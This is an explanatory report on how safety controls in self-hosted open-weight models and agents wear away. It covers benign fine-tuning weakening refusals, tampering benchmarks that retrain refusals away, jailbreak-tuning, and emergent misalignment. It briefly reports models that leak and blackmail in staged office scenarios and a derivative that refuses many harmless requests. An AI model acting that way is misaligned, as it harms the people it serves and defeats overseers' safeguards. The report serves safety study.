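# Durability of Safety Controls in Self-Hosted AI Models and Agents

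## What self-hosting changes about AI safety controls

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware or accounts that the user controls, instead of sending requests to the developer's service. Many people who self-host also install agent software, which lets a model use tools, files and accounts to do things like search a disk, send an email or run code. Both models and agents come with safety controls, which include anything meant to prevent harmful behaviour, from a model's tendency to decline certain requests to a rule that stops an agent from deleting files. The developer maintains these controls on its own service, but the owner of a self-hosted system can change nearly all of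 them, sometimes unintentionally, and the developer cannot restore them.

A model can take a great deal of computing to train and still be small enough to download. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight language models it released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model's 116.8 billion weights fit in a file of about 61 gigabytes. OpenAI offers the files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and users can run them on their own machines or on rented cloud machines.

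People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms because most developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. Users can therefore alter a model freely without being able to check what it was trained on.

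### Why people run their own models

Privacy is the most obvious reason to self-host, since a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its files to anyone else's. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists cost, privacy and greater control as drivers of adoption. Mozilla put the best open model at 60% of the price of the closed leader in September 2026. That comparison uses list prices, though, and someone who self-hosts pays for the hardware instead. High infrastructure or computing cost was the most common complaint among developers in Mozilla's survey.

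Researchers want a model's weights so they can study it from the inside. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the best available. Others want independence from a provider. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Companies also rent out open models, so the share of developers who host their own is presumably lower than 79%.

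A user who chooses an open-weight model now gives up only a few months of progress. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This method counts only publicly available models, so private ones may be further ahead. The lag also varies by skill. For cyber capabilities, an October 2026 estimate in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, is six to seven months.

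### Following one request

Suppose the owner of a small firm runs gpt-oss-20b with agent software on an office computer and asks it to add up this month's invoices and email the total to the accountant. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, receives a request, assembles the context, runs the model, uses tools, replies and saves the session. Safety controls can be placed at several of these steps, and two are in place before the owner types anything.

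Two safety controls lie in the model's weights. The first is data filtering, in which the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model learns less of it. OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data for gpt-oss, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. The second is refusal, the model's trained habit of declining harmful requests, which OpenAI instilled in a later stage of training. The model file contains no readable list of banned topics and no separate setting for refusals. Neither control would affect a request to process an invoice, but if the owner asked for illicit advice, refusal might be the only thing stopping the model from giving it.

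Next the agent software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive. It starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "email only people in the address book". It then puts each message into a chat template, a fixed format that labels who wrote it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank messages by these labels, with system instructions first, then messages from the developer, the user and, last, tools. If the labels are wrong, a line hidden in an invoice could reach the model with the same rank as an order from the owner. Even when the labels are correct, the models don't always follow the ranking. Both gpt-oss models generally did worse on OpenAI's tests of this than o4-mini, which OpenAI hosts itself, and OpenAI concluded that a system prompt may be a weaker defence in gpt-oss.

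An input filter checks a request before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before anyone reads it. Some filters are guard models, separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. A company's hosted service often has such filters built in, but downloaded weights do not, and OpenAI tells developers that they may have to add their own safeguards to match its products. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes before it answers, so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. The company warns that this reasoning can contain language that breaks its safety policies. A developer who shows it to users unfiltered has removed a control without changing the model.

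To open the invoices or send the email, the model must produce text that requests a tool, and the agent software then carries out the request or blocks it. Tool permissions govern that step. For example, the owner might let the agent read one folder, require confirmation before any email, and forbid everything else. The last control is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. If the script that adds up the invoices goes wrong, a well-configured sandbox confines the damage to the files inside it.

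| Control | Who can change it after release | Who else can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nobody can alter what the model has already learned from, but further training can add what the developer left out | Outsiders can seldom inspect even the original data |
| Trained refusals | Anyone with a copy of the weights and the means to train it | Nobody, unless the owner shares the altered copy or lets others test it |
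| System prompt and chat template | Whoever runs the model, by editing text | People with access to the configuration; users of the finished product normally have none |
| Input and output filters | Whoever runs the model, by removing or replacing them | Same as for the system prompt, though users may notice what gets through |
| Tool permissions | The owner or administrator of the agent | Anyone who can inspect that installation's settings |
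| Sandbox | The owner or administrator of the agent | Anyone who can inspect that installation's settings |

The last column does not list the model's developer. Casper and colleagues treat this as a central difficulty. The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse and enforce its rules, but nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model, and users can easily disable external filters. The same freedom lets a careful owner strengthen the controls beyond what the developer provided. For instance, OpenAI notes that developers who use gpt-oss can train it to resist new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) as they find them.

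### How a downloaded model changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new examples, which changes its weights. A clinic might train a general model on two thousand consultation notes, each paired with a summary, until it writes summaries in the clinic's style. The procedure does not distinguish the weights that matter for style from those that matter for refusals.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. If one block of the model is a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning may adjust all million numbers. LoRA instead trains two narrow tables, one 1,000 by 8 and one 8 by 1,000, and multiplies them to get a full-sized table of corrections, which it adds to the original. The clinic then trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million,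 and can keep the add-on as a separate small file.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. It rounds the weights, so 0.7312 might become 0.75. At 16 bits each, the weights of gpt-oss-120b would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits, which lets the model run on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI applied this rounding during later training, so its safety tests covered the rounded model. When a user quantizes another model after its release, the developer may never have tested the resulting version.

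A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, merging, quantization or editing. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built on gpt-oss. It is also a guard model, because OpenAI recommends it for classifying content against a written policy. The clinic's summariser is a derivative too, as is a copy of gpt-oss that a stranger has retrained and uploaded under a new name.

### Recalling a model

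Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show what a developer can do after a mistake. In late April the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which immediately reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything or know about the problem.

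OpenAI had neither remedy for gpt-oss, which it released that August. It acknowledged at the time that attackers could retrain the models to get around refusals, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. Hugging Face could delete the files, and Bengio and colleagues think this kind of removal hinders casual users. But every existing copy would still work and could still be shared.

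Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed, hosted model through the provider's own service, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way. The provider still holds the altered model and can inspect it or shut it down. But central control does not always favour safety. It let the provider roll back the faulty update for everyone, but it had also delivered that update to everyone. A person running a downloaded model would have kept the older, better-behaved version by doing nothing.

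### Three causes of lost protection

The most familiar cause is deliberate removal, in which someone switches off a filter or retrains the model until it no longer refuses. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do this, but downloading a copy that someone else has already altered takes very little skill.

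Accidental erosion happens when owners weaken a model's safety controls without meaning to. The clinic trains its model on harmless summaries and ends up with one that also refuses less. Casper and colleagues list both harmless and hostile fine-tuning among the changes that have brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released. A careless conversion, a wrong chat template or a permission that the owner loosened to get one job done may have a similar effect. The owner has no motive to hide the change, and usually no reason to look for it.

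When a developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected model or software patch, a self-hosted installation keeps running the old version until its owner updates it. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and in Mozilla's survey 24% of developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge. The delay is longer for derivatives. If the maker of the clinic's original model corrects it, the clinic's version stays unchanged until someone repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected weights, and a clinic that is happy with its summaries may well put that off.

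A defence against one of these causes can be useless against another. Refusals that survive hostile retraining do not protect an agent from an unpatched flaw in its software, and a fast update system will not restore a filter that the owner has chosen to remove.

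## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on everyday instructions paired with helpful answers. The models then refused fewer harmful requests, although the data was not meant to teach this. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, credit Qi's group with first demonstrating this effect. Researchers have since found it in models for text, images and speech, but its size varies widely. Some models lose most of their refusals, many lose a few, and a fair number become safer.

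### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. To teach refusals, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and raise the probability of each token in the refusal. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that this training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they called shallow safety alignment ("alignment" means making a model behave as intended). The model learns to begin with "I cannot", and the rest of the refusal follows from those words.

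*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the shallowness. Training changes a model most where its prediction is worst. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the push on that token's score is 1 − p. Suppose that before safety training the model has a 5% chance of opening with a refusal, so the push there is 0.95. Once it has written "I cannot", it gives the next words a probability of, say, 98%, because its training data already included many refusals. The push on those words is only 0.02, so nearly all of the learning goes into the opening.

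Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every later token already has a probability above 1 − ε, then at the start of training the gradient of those probabilities (how strongly they respond to a change in the weights) is smaller than a constant times √(2ε). Their measurements fit the theorem only loosely. In two of Meta's Llama models, the probability of the next token rose steeply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5 rather than close to 1.

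Shallow alignment suggests how fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. In each of the clinic's two thousand training examples, the response goes straight into a summary rather than opening with "I cannot". Training therefore makes the model more likely to start on the task at once. The same weights also handle harmful requests, so the model can become less likely to refuse those too, and once it starts to comply, it tends to continue.

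*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min et al., 2025) reports this shift in models trained on harmless agent tasks. Before the training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began all its refusals on a web-browsing test with "I cannot". Afterwards, it was far more likely to begin with words that start carrying out the task. When the researchers forced each answer to begin with "I can't", the model refused every harmful web task, along with many harmless ones, so it could evidently still refuse. On harmful coding tasks, however, the same opening raised refusals only from about 3% to 11%, so the lost opening cannot fully explain the weakened refusals.

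Other research has qualified the shallow account. Lyu and colleagues show that a model can switch from refusal to compliance well into an answer, so protecting a longer opening would not be enough. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses each request before committing to an answer. In that model, the effect of safety training is spread through the assessment rather than concentrated in the first tokens. Research reviewed in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) also indicates that refusal depends heavily on a small part of a model's internal representation.

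### Updates that conflict with safety

Fine-tuning scores a model only on the new task. When a model is trained to write clinical summaries, for example, its weights shift toward better summaries even if that makes it refuse harmful requests less reliably, and the training score does not show the decline.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed this movement step by step. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights, which gave them a "danger direction", the way the weights travel when a model becomes harmful. A second copy, trained to prefer safe answers, gave them a safety direction. Pushing the original model along the danger direction made it steadily less safe, and pushing it along the other made it safer. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 5,000 ordinary instructions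 and calculated how far its weights had moved along each direction:

distance after t steps = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights, θₜ for the weights after t training steps, and V for the direction.

The distance along the danger direction grew throughout training, while the distance along the safety direction stayed near zero, so the fine-tuning did not simply reverse the safety training. A model trained to rate answers gave the original model a safety score of about 5. The score dropped by only one point while the weights moved the first 6 units along the danger direction, then fell below 1 as the movement slowed. An owner who tests a model after a short training run and finds nothing wrong could still lose the refusals by training for longer.

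The name "danger direction" may be too strong. The team found the direction by training a model to answer questions it would otherwise have refused, so it probably includes some changes that any question-and-answer training would cause. Part of the drift toward danger could therefore be a general shift toward answering questions.

### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Suppose the clinic's fine-tuning data includes questions about fatal doses of common painkillers, with the answers a pharmacist would give. The original model might refuse some of these questions. Training on those examples teaches it to answer where it would have refused, as training on harmful examples would.

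Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested whether training a model to answer harmless instructions it tends to refuse also makes it answer harmful ones. They reworded harmless instructions so that a model tended to refuse them, paired them with the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. A judge model then rated the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). After training on the original instructions, average ratings on three tests ranged from 1.00 to 1.69, close to where the models had started. They ranged from 1.92 to 2.82 after training on the reworded instructions, and from 3.24 to 4.74 after training on openly harmful data. An automated content check flagged none of the reworded examples as harmful.

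Training the model to answer questions led it to answer harmful requests only when it had often refused the training questions at first and could not learn a narrow exception for them. In one comparison, the model initially refused 91% of one training set and 94% of another. It answered 69% of harmful prompts without refusing after training on the first set, but only 5% after training on the second. A superficial pattern in the second set had let it learn an exception. Each condition had only one training run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

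In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied only how suspicious the questions sounded. The judge's rating rose from 1.07 when the model had initially refused 6% of the questions to 2.03 when it had initially refused 88%. A model damaged this way can look normal in daily use. One refused 3.5% of ordinary requests after the training, compared with 3.0% before.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did almost no harm in the safety-offset experiments, but in the study of drifting weights it made Qwen3-8B's safety collapse late in training. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies used different data, models and scores. The safety-offset experiments mostly used 1,000 examples, so training may have ended before the models drifted far enough to fail.

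Audio models offer a more direct test of resemblance. Their encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers, usually stays fixed during fine-tuning, so training doesn't change the measured distance between a harmless recording and a harmful one. Roh and colleagues ranked harmless recordings by that distance and fine-tuned three models on the nearest ones. Before fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio, an open model that answers spoken questions, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the requests in one test. That rose to 87.1% after training on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests, but only to 5.4% after training on a random quarter of the same recordings.

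The 87% is the worst result in the study. On a second test, the same altered model went from 14.2% to only 26.3%. Random samples also had erratic effects. Training on half of the recordings made Kimi-Audio slightly safer on the first test, at 2.9%, but training on three quarters took it to 32.7%. The kind of resemblance that did more damage varied by model. For Qwen2.5-Omni, recordings that sounded like the harmful ones were worse than recordings with similar content. Roh and colleagues looked inside the altered models and found that the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but no longer acted on the difference.

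### What happens to specialised models

Those experiments used data selected or built to expose a mechanism. When people adapt a model for medicine or law without that aim, the effects on refusals are milder and less regular.

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, to models that controlled a simulated hospital robot. They compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often than their originals. The average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). The small version of Google's MedGemma did worse than its original, while the large version did better. The test left limited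 room for further damage because the median open-weight model in the study already committed violations on 72.8% of the instructions.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models on health, legal and financial material and sent them 200 harmful requests. TinyLlama refused none of the requests even before fine-tuning. For the other two models, the share of requests answered without a refusal rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The largest increase was in Google's Gemma-2 2B, from 1.5% to 11.8% after training on harmless medical questions.

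An earlier version of Paramkusham's paper reported a much larger effect. After legal training, Llama 3.2 1B appeared to answer 70.2% of the harmful requests, but almost all of the increase came from a scoring error. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and it missed refusals because the model had started to write curly ones. With the apostrophes corrected, the figure was 10.2%, compared with 8.5% before the training.

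### An audit of published derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited derivatives that other people had published. They picked four small models on Hugging Face that had many derivatives, about 2,700 in all, and used a keyword filter to cut these to roughly 1,300. A language model then checked whether each derivative's description explained its task, training method, data and safety, and Han and Takahashi chose a varied group from the best-documented ones. The main results cover two families, based on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

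The audit used 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts and scored each model from 0 to 100 on four axes. The safety axis measures how often a model avoids giving harmful help, and the cyber axis measures how often it avoids helping with computer attacks. The excess axis measures how readily it answers harmless requests that sound suspicious, and the general axis measures knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average number of points the derivatives lost relative to the developer's safety-trained model, so a minus sign means they improved.

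| Axis | Llama-3.2-1B family (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B family (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Cyber | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Excess | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| General | 9.5 | 9.2 |

One of the eight "derivatives" in the Llama average is the raw model from before Meta's safety training, so its 17.5-point lower safety score doesn't reflect any erosion. Without it, the average loss falls to about 3.1 points. Most of that comes from a single derivative that lost 14.2 points, and the other six lost about 1.3 on average.

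The average for the Qwen models combines large changes in both directions. A coding model lost 13.5 points on safety, while a model trained to call software functions gained 18.5. The function-calling model also lost 29.7 points on the excess axis, meaning it refused far more harmless requests. It may have become less willing to answer anything that sounded risky, which its owner might not consider an improvement.

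The sample is not random, and it deliberately includes unsafe models. One has had its refusals edited out and another was trained on harmful data, yet they scored only 1.9 and 2.7 points below their originals on safety. That is surprisingly little, and it makes me-too comparisons of a few points hard to trust. All the models received a system prompt telling them to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some of the damage. The scoring was noisy too: the three judge models agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of the answers. Han and Takahashi themselves treat the exact figures as indications of direction. (Their paper also proposes a repair, a matter for the later section on testing and repair.)

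### An agent before and after training

Fine-tuning for agent work is a separate case because it rewards a model for carrying out instructions. Hahm and colleagues trained three open-weight models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding. The table tracks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through the web training. The last row is 100% minus the percentages of tasks completed and refused.

| Result | Before | After |
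|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 2.4% | 22.4% |
| Harmful tasks completed | 23.8% | 61.9% |
| Harmful tasks refused | 31.8% | 7.9% |
| Harmful tasks neither completed nor refused | 44.4% | 30.2% |

The first row shows that training made the model much better at using websites, but it can't be compared with the other rows because the harmless and harmful tasks come from different tests. The model's completion rate on the harmful tasks also rose by 38 percentage points. Refusals fell by about 24 points, and the share of tasks that it neither refused nor finished fell by about 14. In net terms, roughly a third of the increase came from greater skill, because the model now completed harmful tasks that it would previously have tried and failed to do.

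After the same web training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both refused and completed more harmful tasks. Its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%, and its completion rate rose from 14.3% to 57.1%. GLM-4-9B-Chat, the third model, also refused slightly more and completed about twice as many. Measuring only refusals would wrongly suggest that both models had become safer. Completions matter more to the people these tasks would harm, but measuring only completions would wrongly suggest that the models' refusals had weakened.

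On coding tasks, refusals fell in all three open-weight models. They also fell in two fine-tuned closed models, only slightly in GPT-4o mini (from 40.1% to 37.0%) and steeply in Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 19.9% to 3.2%).

Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause harms that a refusal test would miss. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on an ordinary set of tool-calling examples led to a small but statistically detectable rise, to 7.3%, in leaking and blackmail in staged office scenarios. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming on a separate test, so the change was narrow.

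Chat tests don't reliably show how a model will behave as an agent. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta (2026) gave five models the same harmful requests as plain text and with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in text led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Gupta did not fine-tune the models, so this gap exists before fine-tuning weakens any refusals. To measure what fine-tuning changed, an agent's owner has to test the original model with the same tools. Otherwise, the existing gap will look like an effect of fine-tuning.

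### Emergent misalignment

A model trained on harmful material in one narrow subject sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment after models they had trained only to write insecure code expressed hostility to humans and gave malicious advice. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports the same effect in Gemma3-4B, a model that takes both pictures and text, after it was trained on racial stereotypes about photographs of faces. For each question on an unrelated subject, a judge model scored the worst of three answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average was 70.7 for questions with pictures and 41.2 for text-only questions, while the original model scored 1.4 on the questions with pictures. This differs from the clinic's problem because the training data was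 harmful. But an owner who never reads through a large data set could cause it by accident, since in Gulati and Raval's tests misalignment rose sharply when only 10% of the training examples were harmful.

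## How much deliberate retraining built-in refusals withstand

The clinic weakened its model by accident, but someone who wants a model that never refuses can choose training examples for that purpose and repeat the training until the refusals are gone. In the largest published test of such retraining, every open-weight model tested afterward gave detailed answers to most harmful requests and kept at least 90% of its general ability.

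Ordinary safety testing can't show how much deliberate retraining a model's refusals withstand. An evaluator who sends prompts to the released model will find some harmful behaviours and miss others. Che, Casper and colleagues point out in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* that the result is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Users of an open-weight model can also run altered versions that the evaluator never saw.

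### Measuring durability

Durability is how much of a control's effect remains after a specified kind and amount of change. Both matter because a model might keep its refusals through a hundred training steps but lose them by the thousandth, or lose them within fifty steps of a different kind of training. (A step is one update of the weights, computed from a small batch of examples.) To measure durability, researchers apply the change to a copy of the model and score the copy for harmfulness and general ability. They call the change tampering if it weakens the safeguards, even unintentionally.

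StrongREJECT, the most common harmfulness score, runs from 0 to 1. A judge model grades the tested model's answers to a set of harmful requests. Refusals score 0, and other answers score higher the more specific and convincing they are. A simple count of refusals would treat a vague or rambling answer the same as a detailed one.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TAMPERBENCH* why the second score is needed. Before any retraining, Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the questions on a general-ability test correctly. The team retrained all of its weights on harmful examples and picked the version with the highest harmfulness score, ignoring any other effects of the retraining. That version got 18% on the same test, where guessing among the ten options would get 10%. Despite its harmfulness score, a model that has lost so much of its ability is unlikely to be much use to a criminal.

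General ability can't stand in for harmfulness either. Across 48 combinations of model and change, the two moved largely independently (a rank correlation of −0.39). TamperBench, the test suite that the team built, therefore looks for the most harmful version among those that are still able:

worst-case harmfulness = the largest H(θ′) for which A(θ′) ≥ 0.9 × A(θ)

Here θ is the original weights, θ′ an altered version, H the harmfulness score and A the general-ability test score. For Qwen3-8B the cut-off is about 53%, so the 18% version is excluded. Harmfulness scores rose further when the team allowed a loss of 20% instead of 10%, so the cap affects the result and has to be reported with it.

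### A search across 21 models

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama that other researchers had specially defended against tampering. The team applied nine kinds of change:

- Six kinds retrain the model on harmful examples. They include fine-tuning of all the weights, LoRA, fine-tuning in another language, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to comply when a request has a certain framing.
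- Two kinds, fine-tuning of all the weights and LoRA, use only harmless text.
- One kind leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal representation of a request while it runs.

Fine-tuning can succeed or fail depending on its settings, and earlier durability tests had often tried only a few. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautioned against relying too heavily on defences that had passed such tests. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Few Steps Further* that this earlier paper found a different random seed or set of training examples could overturn the published conclusions about two of those defences. TamperBench therefore runs 40 trials for each pairing of model and change, with a search program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones. The eight kinds of change that involve fine-tuning account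 for 6,720 training runs. The TamperBench team did not run a search for the ninth kind, because each attempt required seven or eight times the resources.

Every model, including the specially defended ones, had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

The kind of harmful retraining made little difference. One form of jailbreak-tuning produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but its average of 0.84 was barely above the 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights and the 0.81 for LoRA. Even the two least effective kinds averaged 0.76. A defence that blocked only the most effective kind would therefore achieve very little. The method that doesn't alter the weights had milder effects on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, though its score is probably too low because the team tested it without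 a search.

A high final score doesn't always mean that retraining removed many refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest scores in the study, but it had scored 0.64 before retraining, so it had few refusals to remove.

### Whether safety training leaves a trace

Most developers publish both a raw version of a model, which has learned only to continue text, and a chat version trained to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests. If the chat training made a model harder to corrupt, the chat version should end up less harmful than the raw one after the same retraining. The table gives the average score across the harmful kinds of change, from a second, stricter judge that the team used to check its results.

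| Model | Raw version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

In the Qwen3 family, the chat versions were somewhat less harmful. By the main judge's count, the retrained chat version with 4 billion weights refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for the raw version, and its answers were slightly less specific. At 8 billion weights, refusal rates were almost the same (11% for the chat version and 10% for the raw version).

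After retraining, the Llama chat versions were more harmful than the raw ones. Both versions of the 8-billion-weight model refused 10% of requests, so Meta's refusal training no longer had a measurable effect. But Meta's instruction-following training, which makes a chat model useful to the clinic, survived and made the harmful answers slightly more detailed and convincing.

Small models can similarly look durable because they write worse answers. After harmful retraining, the smallest raw Qwen3 model scored 0.76 and the largest 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10%).

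### Larger models

Many people self-host models far larger than 8 billion weights, so Hossain and colleagues also tested larger models, though with only 30 trials for each pairing and one or two kinds of change. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 after harmful LoRA training and 0.88 after jailbreak-tuning, compared with 0.81 and 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after harmful LoRA training, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. These are too few models to establish a trend, but the results don't suggest that refusals are harder to remove from larger models. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports that tampering with a model of 320 billion weights cut its refusal rates on seven tests from 51–100% to 8–48%.

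### Harmless fine-tuning in the same test

The two harmless kinds of change also raised harmfulness, with little loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their average score was 0.35, against 0.85 for the harmful kinds. The 0.35 probably overstates what a well-meaning owner should expect, because the search again picked the most harmful of the 40 trials. The clinic would choose its settings for the quality of its summaries, and those settings are unlikely to be the most harmful combination.

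The outcome of fine-tuning varies by chance, even with fixed settings. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two collections of harmless instructions, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). Every fine-tuned model fulfilled many more of the 440 unsafe requests than the original had. The largest difference between runs was in a Llama model, which fulfilled 73% of the requests after one run and 82% after another. These figures are not comparable with TamperBench's 0.35, because Fraser and colleagues counted every fulfilled request in full, however mild the answer.

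They also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Harmfulness rose far less, so most of the damage came from the unfamiliar answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

### Following the whole training run

TamperBench scores a model once, at the end of each trial. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that this hides how long the safeguards lasted. They retrained eleven models for 500 steps each and tested them at the start and after every 100 steps. Their safety score is the share of questions about hazardous biology that a model gets wrong, so it measures missing knowledge and not refusals. Their ability score is the average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two at each check and add up the results over the whole run, which gives what they call the tamper resistance integral:

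integral = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × ability(t) dt

Here t is the training step and T is the last step. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they are evidently averages over the run rather than raw areas, which would be 500 times larger.

Suppose that two models both have an ability score of 0.6 throughout retraining, and that their safety scores both fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The first model's safety score drops after 400 steps and the second's after 50, so corrupting the first takes eight times as much training. A test at the end gives both models the same result, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Averaged over the run, the first scores 0.37 and the second 0.20.

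The score also depends on whether safety and ability are multiplied before or after averaging. If a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the run, then fully able but completely unsafe for the second, its safety and ability both average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. Multiplying at each step gives 0, which is right because the model was never safe and useful at the same time. This is also why a specially defended Llama model came last in the ranking. Its safety score stayed high, but its general ability had collapsed.

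The declines were uneven. Models sometimes recovered for a while before getting worse again, so a single test during a recovery could make a model look more durable than it was.

The ranking itself is less reliable, because each test had only 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points on every accuracy figure. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3 (0.334) beat both a smaller version (0.277) and a larger one (0.284). When Dahlgren and Muhamed changed one training setting, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.314 to 0.292, a bigger difference than the gap between second and fifth place.

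The integral also mixes durability with what a model already knew. A model that never learned any hazardous biology would guess wrong on about three quarters of four-option questions, and so earn a high safety score throughout without any safeguard. Isolating durability would require comparing each model with its own starting point.

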